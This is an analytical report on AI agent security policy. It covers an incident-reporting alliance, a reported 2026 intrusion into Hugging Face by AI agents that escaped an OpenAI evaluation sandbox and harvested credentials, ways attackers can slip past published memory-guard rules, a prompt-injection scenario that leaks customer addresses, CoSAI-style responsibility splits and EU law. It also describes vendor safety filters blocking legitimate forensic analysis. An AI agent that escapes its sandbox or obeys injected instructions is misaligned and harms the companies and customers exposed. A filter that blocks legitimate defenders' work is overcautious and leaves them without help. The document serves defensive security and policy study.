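- **72 hours:** tell customers whose data the incident exposed.
- **Four business days:** send the exchange a confidential report.
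- **30 days:** publish preliminary findings.
- **90 days:** report on the state of repairs.

The records would include prompts, tool calls, logs, software versions and approvals, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a control that everyone else relied on. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and policies for other companies to load into their own systems. For an agent that reaches real systems by mistake, the draft suggests blocking all network traffic by default, listing the permitted targets and stopping the agent automatically when its scope is unclear.

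Pooling evidence makes sense because a single company may see a particular failure only once and treat it as a fluke. But whoever reports a failure faces embarrassment and legal risk, while competitors learn from it without facing either. The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation. To reduce the risks of reporting, NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly.

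SAFE offers no such protection. TinyFish quotes a line from the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", which means a customer could use the logs a company keeps for the exchange to help sue it. A company that must publish findings within 30 days also won't stay anonymous for long. TinyFish has no special authority here, but the objection is sound, and only lawmakers could fully resolve it.

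Membership is another weak point. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, though the proposal followed incidents in which their models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies. The exchange is supposed to cover proprietary systems on the same terms as open ones, so both companies could take part without making their systems open. For the same reason, SAFE's success would support sharing evidence more than sharing code. No adopted version seems to have appeared by early December.

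### The Hugging Face intrusion

The alliance's main evidence is an attack on one of its own members. Over a weekend in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attack proceeded:

1. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, and ran code on one of the company's machines.
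2. The agents took over the underlying server and collected credentials for the company's cloud systems.
3. They used the credentials to move into several internal clusters of machines.

The agents reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. When it published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that the incident happened during an evaluation of its own models.

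Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of days, without any of the attack data or the credentials in it leaving the company.

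Alliance members such as Red Hat and publications such as Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) have since credited the open model with more.

| Account | What it credits to open models |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Analysing the log |
| Fortune | Detecting the attack and establishing its scope |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Detecting the attack and responding to it |
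| NVIDIA | Analysing the attack and containing it |
| Red Hat | Driving the "actual mitigations and protections" |
| Linux Foundation | Making both the analysis and the repair possible at all |

Hugging Face says AI helped detect the attack, but doesn't name the model. It describes containment as ordinary security work, in which staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Knowing quickly which credentials the agents had touched presumably helped, so the wider claims have some basis. But the Linux Foundation's claim that Hugging Face could fix the problem "only because" it had open models goes well beyond what Hugging Face wrote.

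Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it isn't a neutral source, and it doesn't say which closed models it tried. But it published its account before the alliance existed, and said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its narrower advice is that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

That advice seems right, because a defender who runs the model controls the filters and keeps the data. Closed vendors can partly make up for this by giving approved defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that its Daybreak programme already gives such access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several national agencies. The results it reports are mostly about finding software flaws, not investigating live attacks.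 OpenAI also decides who qualifies, and a company that first applies in the middle of an intrusion may have to wait.

The incident supports open enforcement much less. Two barriers failed, OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face's dataset software, and nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that an open licence would have prevented either failure. Hugging Face's repairs would work the same way under any licence. The filters that blocked the investigation are more relevant, because they were a vendor's built-in enforcement and they stopped legitimate work. Hugging Face had no control over that policy, but access to the source code doesn't guarantee control, because a service's operator can still refuse to adjust an open-source filter. A closed service with a suitable setting for verified investigators would have solved the problem.

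### Inspection, and attackers who read the rules

The alliance's first argument for open enforcement is that defenders can inspect it. The Linux Foundation claims that transparency has "repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". The obvious objection is that attackers can inspect open enforcement too.

Cryptographers have long dealt with this objection. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, so if the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army changes its keys and keeps using the same design.

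Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but it doesn't follow that publishing a system makes it stronger. The principle works best for mechanisms with something like a key, a small secret that is hard to guess and easy to replace, and only some checks on agents have one.

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program, contains both kinds. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an injected instruction that gets into the notes can influence every later session. Agent Memory Guard screens whatever the agent writes to its memory or reads back, and a policy file determines whether to allow, redact, quarantine or block a suspect item.

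Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports the project's own benchmark of 55 cases, 40 of them attacks and 15 harmless. The program caught 37 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms. It caught every prompt injection and every attempt to change a protected entry, and missed three other cases:

- a GitHub access token with 37 characters after its prefix, where the program looked for exactly 36
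- a Google key with 38 characters after its prefix, where the program looked for 35
- a block of data of 58,913 bytes, just below the size limit of 64 kilobytes

The benchmark is too small to establish the error rates precisely. Even if the program wrongly flagged 18% of harmless items, it would have about a 5% chance of judging 15 of them without a mistake. The misses are more informative because they show how an attacker could read the size limit in the published rules and stay below it.

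| Check | What an attacker gains from reading the rule |
|---|---|
| Compare a fixed entry with its stored SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of its contents | Nothing. Any change to the entry produces a different fingerprint |
| Refuse changes to protected entries | Nothing. The check depends on which entry the agent is changing, whatever the wording |
| Search for passwords and keys by pattern | A way past it, such as encoding the key or splitting it in two |
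| Flag unusually large items | The size to stay below, though a second check for sudden growth may help |
| Search for typical phrases of prompt injection | Probably a list of phrases to avoid |

The first two checks are hard limits and satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the attacker can't replace the stored fingerprint or edit the list of protected entries. The others recognise attacks by their appearance, and publication weakens them. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current rules a first layer. She plans to test them against attacks written by someone who knows the rules, which the first benchmark didn't include. She also plans to let deployers add private detectors outside the published policy.

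Keeping some detectors private is a sensible compromise. A hidden pattern protects less well than a secret key, since an attacker can discover it by trial and error, but each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Publishing a classifier's weights removes that chance. NVIDIA lists Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral released with open weights, among the alliance's contributions. An attacker can download it and try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through. A classifier that runs only on its vendor's servers is harder to practise against, though anyone with an account can still try.

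A deployer can also use open software without publishing its own settings. For example, a shop's list of permitted network destinations still blocks all others if an attacker reads it, but the attacker can learn from it which permitted service to try, so the shop has no reason to publish it.

Another objection is that nobody may be inspecting open code, as happened with Heartbleed. AI has made inspection much easier, but most of the flaws it finds remain unpatched. Until they are fixed, more inspection may help attackers as much as defenders.

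Inspection is even less useful for open weights than for open code. A programmer can read a gateway's code and find a missing check, but nobody can read billions of parameters and work out what the model will do. Downloading a model lets people run more tests on it, which helps, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

### Portability, and flaws that everyone shares

The alliance also says that portable defences keep working when a company changes its model or vendor. For example, a company that has written its rules in Cedar can move them to any product that supports Cedar. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced in October that GitLab was joining the alliance, gives the freedom to choose models and vendors as one of the reasons.

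However, portability depends on a common rule format such as Cedar, which a closed product can support and an open-source product might not. Open code does make it easier for outsiders to add that support.

The drawback of a common component is that everyone who uses it shares its flaws, as developers who relied on MCP's official kit to start local servers found out. Suppose 100 companies each need a gateway, and each gateway on the market has a 10% chance of a serious flaw this year. If all 100 use the same gateway, there is a 10% chance that every company is affected. If they divide equally among five gateways with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of the gateways is flawed rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The average number of companies affected is ten in both cases.

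Variety therefore makes small incidents more common and disasters much rarer. A shared gateway could still be the better choice if pooled effort makes flaws less likely, or if everyone installs fixes promptly. This trade-off matters for OpenShell because other members have begun to build on it. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of it, and Okta is showing how agents inside it can sign in to company applications. If enough products depend on OpenShell, it could become the "single point of failure" that NVIDIA promises to avoid.

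### No single controller

NVIDIA warns that restrictions on open models would concentrate power in a few closed providers, but control of its own alliance was similarly concentrated at first. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the project and asked why NVIDIA hadn't given it a neutral home from the start. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, a little over five weeks after its launch.

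The foundation now vets new members, so NVIDIA no longer controls that important decision. NVIDIA is still the most visible participant. Weatherford publicly defended the alliance in October, and NVIDIA used its own conference to present Model Risk Bench, whose risk definitions it wrote with Microsoft.

NVIDIA also has a lot of money at stake. Organisations that run open models themselves need chips, and NVIDIA is the leading supplier. In March NVIDIA (2026) announced a separate coalition, Nemotron, whose members would develop an open model on NVIDIA's own cloud service. In September NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, a purchase that Infosecurity Magazine still described as expected in December. Once it goes through, NVIDIA will own the site where many developers get their open models, as well as the company whose experience is the alliance's best evidence.

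NVIDIA profits from closed models as well. HotHardware mentions reports that NVIDIA was negotiating roughly $250 billion in financial guarantees for an OpenAI data centre. So it has little reason to want closed developers to fail, but it also benefits from having many other customers. Weatherford acknowledged a political aim, telling his audience in Prague that NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on open and closed models.

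For software, the licence makes this matter less, because members who disliked NVIDIA's plans for OpenShell could develop their own copy, as with MCP. Downloaded weights offer similar protection, since Z.ai can't withdraw the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face already has. But nobody can withdraw an attacker's copy either. The Linux Foundation accepts that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

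Open enforcement software has a milder form of the same problem. A project that finds a serious flaw in its gateway can publish a corrected version the same day, but unlike a vendor that updates its own product, it may not know who is running the old one.

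## Shared responsibility frameworks, from cloud computing to agents

A vendor's classifier, an open-source gateway and an operating system's rules can all protect the same agent. If customer records leak anyway, somebody has to work out whose part failed and who should fix it. Cloud companies faced this problem when businesses began moving their data onto rented computers. They responded with the shared responsibility model, a written division of security duties between the provider and its customers. Several organisations now want something similar for AI.

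### How the cloud model divides the work

Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. The customer's share depends on the service. Someone who rents a virtual server has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. With S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system too, and the customer decides what to store, whether to encrypt it and who may read it.

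Each party is mostly responsible for what it controls. AWS maintains the hardware, which customers can't repair, and leaves file permissions to customers because it can't know which files they want the public to read. Dividing the work clearly doesn't make either party's share easy, and S3 customers made a great many mistakes in theirs.

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, so a leak usually means the customer changed a setting. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, checked 240,461 buckets and found that anyone could list the files in 11.01% of them, read files in 8.46% and write to 2.29%. Some of these buckets were presumably public on purpose, since companies use S3 to publish images and downloads. Public write access is harder to justify, and the researchers found 191 websites that it made vulnerable.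 Fortune (2017) reported that a marketing firm working for the Republican National Committee had exposed information about more than 198 million Americans. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *Stratosphere*, argue that most earlier studies underestimated the problem because they looked for buckets with easily guessed names.

S3's access settings were easy to get wrong. S3 had two overlapping ways to grant access, and one option, "AuthenticatedUsers", admitted anybody with an AWS account. A hurried administrator could easily think the name meant the company's own users.

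### Amazon moves the line

Under AWS's model, the customers were at fault, but AWS took on more of the work anyway. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any other setting that would make a bucket public, and turned it on by default for buckets that customers created through its website. But many companies create buckets with scripts, and those buckets didn't get the block by default. In *Advanced Notice* (2022), AWS promised the same default for every new bucket. The change began on 5 April 2023 and had reached all regions by the end of the month, according to AWS (2023).

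AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that an attempt to make a new bucket public now fails with an error. A customer who wants a public bucket must first remove the block, which takes a separate command and a separate permission. The customer still decides who may read the data, but one careless setting no longer makes it public.

The evidence that this worked is mixed. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which uses data from the monitoring company's customers, found that the share of S3 buckets with public access blocked rose from 73% to 79% in a year. The share that were effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. AWS had left existing buckets alone, so old mistakes stayed in place, and some of the public buckets were surely public on purpose. Microsoft made a similar change to Azure in November 2023, and the public share there fell from 5% to 2.6%. In 2025, Tafani-Dereeper wrote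 in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that adoption of the blocks was levelling off and that medical and financial records were still leaking.

Some defaults in cloud AI services are also unsafe. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Azure's Foundry service creates long-lived access keys by default, and that 97% of the organisations using it leave this unchanged. Only 17% of organisations that use Amazon's Bedrock service use its equivalent keys. The gap is large, although the two figures measure slightly different things, since a key can exist without anybody using it. Anyone who steals a key can use the service until someone revokes the key. Under the cloud model, the customer is responsible for securing the key, even if the provider created it without being asked.

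### CoSAI's layers and roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has produced the most detailed version for AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers and the people around it into eight roles:

| Layer | Roles | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Users; governance staff, such as risk officers | Decide how much risk is acceptable |
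| Information | Data providers | Classify data and record where it came from |
| Application | Application developers; agent framework providers | Check inputs and control the use of tools |
| Platform | Platform providers; model-serving providers; agent framework providers | Run models in isolated environments |
| Model | Model providers | Test the model and disclose its weaknesses |

One company can have several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, serves it and builds the application. The customer's share of responsibility also depends on what it buys, as in cloud computing. A business that subscribes to ChatGPT mainly has to govern its data and its staff. If it builds an agent on a rented platform, it also has to design the application securely. If it runs an open-weight model on rented servers, it has to supply all the guardrails itself.

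CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". The rule uses a distinction from management charts, in which the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result, so several companies can work on a control but only one answers for it. CoSAI hopes this will end arguments in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the developers blame the model.

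### A leak in which several controls fail

CoSAI tests the rule on a prompt injection that gets past the guardrails of a customer service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Suppose the online shop from the section on open-source enforcement bought its support agent from a developer, who built it on a rented platform with another company's model. A ticket tells the agent to add other customers' addresses to its reply, and the agent does so.

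| Party | Its duty in CoSAI's example | What happened at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Answer for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and document known weaknesses | The model obeyed the ticket, though its documentation had warned of this |
| Platform provider | Isolate customers from one another, to contain the damage | The isolation worked, but the attack didn't need to cross it |
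| Application developer | Build guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | The filter missed the instruction, and the agent could read every record |
| The shop | Classify the data, define what the agent may read and plan for incidents | Nobody had told the developer to restrict the agent to one customer's record |

This is useful as a plan for repairs because each party can act without waiting for the others to admit fault. The model provider can train the model further, the developer can limit the database queries, and the shop can write down what the agent needs.

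The rule can give every control an owner, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The addresses would not have leaked if the model had ignored the ticket, if the developer had limited the queries, or if the shop had asked for a limit and checked that it worked. The model provider, the developer and the shop can therefore each say truthfully that another party could have prevented the leak. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework doesn't define the consequences of a failure and leaves them to law, contracts and company policy, so the shop's customers may have nobody in particular to claim from.

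The rule also depends on the parties agreeing on what each component is. In the example, the application developer is accountable for limits on data access, but in CoSAI's chart of components the deploying organisation is accountable for "identity and access management" and the developer has only a supporting part. The filter that screens tickets for injected instructions could reasonably count as "content filtering", for which the model provider is accountable, or as an "application safety system", for which the developer is. The parties might agree on a label when they sign a contract, but they have good reason to disagree after a leak.

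Some of the controls also have no clear point of failure. It's easy to check whether a database limit exists, but a model that resists 99 out of 100 injected instructions hasn't clearly failed when it follows the last one, and CoSAI doesn't set an acceptable rate. Model providers can be sure of meeting only the documentation part of their duty, and once they document a weakness, the developer and the shop have to deal with it.

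The comparison with the cloud is weakest where security depends on the customer's settings. A customer can make an S3 bucket private by changing its settings, but no setting makes a model immune to prompt injection, so a deployer can follow all the instructions and still fail to secure the agent. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* tells developers never to put untrusted data in the same context as a system prompt, yet the safer prompt it recommends puts a database record between tags right after the instructions. The tags probably help, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the record. Google Cloud's advice to give the agent few permissions and to block tools from changing important live resources is much sounder because the customer can carry it out.

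### Who answers for a tool call

CoSAI gives agent framework providers the "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, and application developers a "supporting responsibility". This entry matters more than most of the others because these controls are the enforcement point. But the component chart reverses the roles, making the application developer accountable for plug-ins, data connections and safety systems, with the framework provider in support.

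The two can be reconciled if they refer to different parts of the check. Elsewhere in the document, framework providers build the permission system, developers set the access boundaries and organisations define the business rules. On that reading, the framework provider must ensure that every tool call reaches the check, and the developer must ensure that the check gives the right answer. Linux divides the work similarly between the kernel and its security modules. This division would be a good rule for agents, and CoSAI should have stated it explicitly, because a developer can't work out from "primary" and "supporting" which part they are responsible for.

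The wording would matter in a real dispute. When web applications let strangers choose which program an MCP host started, OX Security wanted the official software kit to prevent it, while Anthropic, by OX's account, left the matter to developers. If the kit counts as an agent framework, CoSAI's list of roles favours OX and its component chart favours Anthropic. (An Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee, though the framework says it doesn't necessarily represent the views of all members.)

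For the most independent agents, CoSAI departs from its rule of a single accountable party. It grades autonomy from level 0, where the software only provides information, to level 5, where an agent makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. The user's organisation answers for the agent's actions at levels 0 and 1, and the application developer answers for them at levels 2 and 3. At levels 4 and 5, the framework provider and the application developer have "shared accountability". This fits such systems, because the harness's behaviour is hard to separate from the application's. But these are also the agents whose failures could do the most damage, and no single party is accountable for them.

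A chart that summarises the framework has a plainer mistake. It marks every layer as managed by the provider under all four ways of buying AI, even layers for which it gives the customer full accountability. A buyer who relied on that page alone could misread who is responsible for which layers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum wants guidance to address each party according to the layers that party directly controls, and doesn't look for a single accountable party.

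| | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Number of roles | Eight | Five |
| Basis for assigning duties | One accountable party for each component | Direct control over a layer |
| Model developers | Answer for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection | Have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection |
| Deployers | Classify data, set rules and plan for incidents | Sandbox the agent, limit its permissions and monitor it |
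| Makers of tools and harnesses | Primary responsibility for safe tool execution | A definition of the role, but no duties |
| Outside websites and services | No role of their own | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Follow policy and report problems | Decide how much access to grant |

The Forum is right to include outside services. The shop's helpdesk service handles every reply before it reaches a customer, so it could block one that contains someone else's address. CoSAI doesn't have an obvious place for a company like that.

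The empty entry for tools and harnesses is strange, because the Forum calls the harness a natural control point. Several of the companies behind the Forum make harnesses as well as models, and they may have thought the duties of developers already covered them. But the list assigns almost no duties to a company that makes only a harness.

The Forum also relies heavily on users, and notes that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions they have granted. The same was true of S3 customers. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the prompts they see, and many have written rules that allow almost anything. Users technically control those settings, but experience with storage buckets suggests that the vendor's defaults will have more effect than reminders that the choice is theirs.

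### Where unpaid maintainers fit

Neither framework has a role for someone who maintains open-source software without pay. Suppose the shop's agent opens spreadsheets with a free library, and a flaw in the library lets a malicious file run code. The library's maintainer didn't build the application, doesn't run the platform and doesn't know that the shop uses the library.

Under CoSAI's definitions, a volunteer who publishes a free agent framework would have primary responsibility for the safety of every tool call that passes through it, which is unreasonable. The minimum evidence CoSAI expects from agent providers includes a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines an organisation's controls over several months. A business can pay for such an audit, but a volunteer is unlikely to. The usual open-source licence also already disclaims liability.

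CoSAI handles open models more sensibly, making a customer who downloads one and runs it on rented servers responsible for its safety, including all guardrails and monitoring. The same approach would work for code. Whoever builds a free component into a product, or uses it on customers' data, would be responsible for it there, because they chose the component, know what it can reach and usually earn money from the result. A company such as Red Hat, which sells NVIDIA's OpenShell as part of its own platform, could also take on that responsibility by contract for deployers who don't want it.

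That would still leave the flaw in the original library. The shop's developer could correct its own copy, pay for a repair or switch to another library, but it couldn't order the maintainer to do anything. If users corrected their own copies without sharing the fix, everyone else would keep the flaw, which is the problem Akrites is trying to solve. Making users of the code accountable is fair to maintainers, but it doesn't pay for maintenance. European law gives some organisations behind open-source projects limited duties, which the next section covers.

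### Is prompt injection a security flaw?

A division of duties is of little use if the company that is responsible for a problem won't accept reports of it. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article in Security Boulevard, is by someone whose company found ways to steal data through AI tools, take over AI browsers and corrupt agents' memories. It says that when the company's researchers reported the flaws, vendors "almost universally" replied that they were out of scope. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but not for prompt injection or browser weaknesses, and often described attacks as social engineering or user misuse.

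The article names no vendors, so nobody can check the complaint against particular replies. It is now out of date for at least one large vendor, OpenAI, which pays for reports through two bug bounty programmes, one for security and a newer one for safety. The safety programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text can reliably hijack someone else's agent, and any data theft that results. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the two teams may pass reports to each other, so researchers shouldn't be turned away for picking the wrong programme.

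Part of the complaint still holds, because the safety programme exists for problems that may not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability. Whether a problem is labelled a vulnerability could affect how urgently a company fixes it and whether customers are warned. Requiring an attack to work "reliably" also excludes some real dangers, because an attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. OpenAI has a practical reason for this condition, since its staff have to reproduce an attack before they can fix the flaw. A bounty pays whoever finds a flaw and does not compensate customers whose data was stolen through it.

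According to Security Boulevard, the cloud industry has already solved the problem "conceptually", and the same division of duties should apply to AI. Vendors would have to enforce sandboxes and permissions on their platforms, and customers would have to vet the extensions they add. This is reasonable, but S3 customers leaked records for years under a clear division of duties, and they needed a safer default as well.

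### What is left to contracts

Since CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law and contracts, a deployer's protection depends on what its suppliers have signed. Under CoSAI's timetable, organisations add responsibility charts to their vendor contracts in the month after a 30-day planning phase. A large bank might manage that, but a small shop that buys a subscription on standard terms has little bargaining power.

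A contract can also name the responsible party and still leave the customer with nearly all the loss. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract capped its liability at a small fraction of the losses Delta claimed. The size of such a cap matters to a deployer at least as much as how duties are divided. CoSAI recommends that buyers of fully autonomous agents demand clauses that make the framework provider accountable for the agent's decisions across domains, but it doesn't suggest a liability amount or any wording.

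CoSAI's list of evidence may be more useful in practice, because a buyer can ask for documents before signing. Model providers would supply the results of attacks by their own testers, and agent providers would document how a person can override the agent. For agents at levels 4 and 5, CoSAI wants the shutdown switch tested every month or after each deployment. Most vendors would have to disclose more than they do now, since few publish even the results of their internal safety tests.

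People outside these contracts will usually turn to the company they dealt with. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot described a more generous policy on bereavement fares than the airline had. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the passenger $812.02. The mistake was not a security failure, but the shop would be in a similar position if its agent sent one customer's address to another. The affected customer would complain to the shop, which could try to recover any compensation it paid from the developer, the platform or the model provider, as far as its contracts allowed.

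## How European law divides duties between manufacturers and open-source projects

Contracts largely determine who pays when an agent fails, but two European laws set duties that suppliers can't avoid by contract. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and hardware on the EU market. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product. Both laws put most of the burden on commercial suppliers and exempt much open-source software.

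| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty under the Act to report attacks and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | The Directive's rules, for products that reach the market from then on |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's other duties for manufacturers, and all its duties for open-source stewards |

### What a manufacturer has to do

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* notes that this includes those who offer the product for free. Companies outside the EU that sell there also count, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience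 Act* (2026).

The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and ship it in a secure default configuration, without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under these rules Microsoft would have struggled to justify shipping Windows XP with its firewall off. The manufacturer must also fix flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer can stop patching old versions if users can move to the latest one for free, which helps with products such as coding agents that change every week.

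These rules suit ordinary software flaws better than prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions planted in a web page seems to fit that definition, even if the vendor calls it something else. But every current agent has this weakness and every vendor knows about it, so a literal reading of the rules would keep all current agents off the market.

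Regulators probably won't go that far, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers can't base the risk assessment on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. For an email agent, that might mean a hard limit on who can receive its messages. Nobody will know how strictly regulators apply this until after December 2027.

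The reporting duty already applies, even to products that were on the market before it began. When a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

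Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the reporting deadline starts to run once the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. The manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith unless there is evidence of an attack. If an agent escapes its sandbox to finish a task, no malicious actor is involved, so its manufacturer would have to decide whether the escape counts as a severe incident.

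Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. This partly addresses the problem Ross Anderson pointed out, that software companies bear little of the loss caused by flaws in their products.

The Act may put a heavier burden on independent suppliers of enforcement tools than on agent vendors that build enforcement in. Firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and container runtimes are on a list of important products that normally need an assessment by an outside body. Orrick notes that only a product's core function determines whether it is on the list. A company that sells a gateway for agents might therefore need an outside assessment, while an agent vendor that builds in a similar gateway could assess its own product. Commercial suppliers of open-source products on the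 list can also do their own assessments if they publish their technical documentation. It isn't clear yet whether a gateway for agents counts as a firewall.

The Act's main duties seem unchanged as of early December 2026. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed, but its current consolidated text still has the original publication date of 20 November 2024. Better Regulation's *Definitions* (2024), a copy of the article that defines the Act's terms, lists no known changes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms the original dates and connects the guidance to the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital law.

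### When open-source software is exempt

The manufacturer's duties apply to free and open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity. Using it to make money from another service can also count, as can requiring users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

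How a project's development is funded doesn't determine whether it is commercial. A project can accept money or engineers from companies and publish regular releases without becoming commercial. Orrick adds that a donation link doesn't change this, even if donations exceed costs, unless users in effect have to donate to get access. People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties, and neither does a site that only hosts the code.

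The Act has a middle category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces the relevant article, which requires stewards to have a documented policy that encourages secure development, good handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting.

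Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities and, if they help develop the software, report attacks on it. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, both duties start on 11 December 2027, fifteen months after manufacturers' reporting duty began. Stewards are exempt from fines, but they can't give the software the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules.

If a company sells one version of its software and gives away an almost identical one, the guidance treats it as the manufacturer of the first and the steward of the second, according to Orrick. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

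A manufacturer that builds an exempt component into its product has to make sure that the component doesn't compromise the product. It can check the component's update history, search public databases for known flaws or run its own tests. If it finds a flaw, it has to tell the maintainer, fix the flaw and, where applicable, share the fix. CoSAI's voluntary framework has no such rule for code. The duty to share should lead companies to keep fewer fixes to themselves, but maintainers who already get too many reports may also get more of them.

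### What open-source groups objected to, and what they won

The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) had no category for stewards. It exempted non-commercial open source, but only in an introductory recital, and it counted paid technical support as a sign of commerce. Open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on development, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, feared that it could be financially liable for companies' products because they contained Python code.

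They won a good deal in the final Act, which created the lighter regime for stewards, protected contributors and code-hosting sites, and made clear that corporate funding alone doesn't make a project commercial. It also made the companies that profit from free components mainly responsible for checking them.

Critics of the reporting rules won a smaller concession. Security researchers had objected that many government bodies would learn of unpatched flaws within a day, and that any of them might leak the flaws or use them for spying. The law kept the 24-hour deadline, but it lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional circumstances. The Commission specified the conditions for such delays in December 2025.

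*CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026) presents the first reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act as approachable, with harder requirements still to come. But the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, found that about two-thirds of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act, according to *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026).

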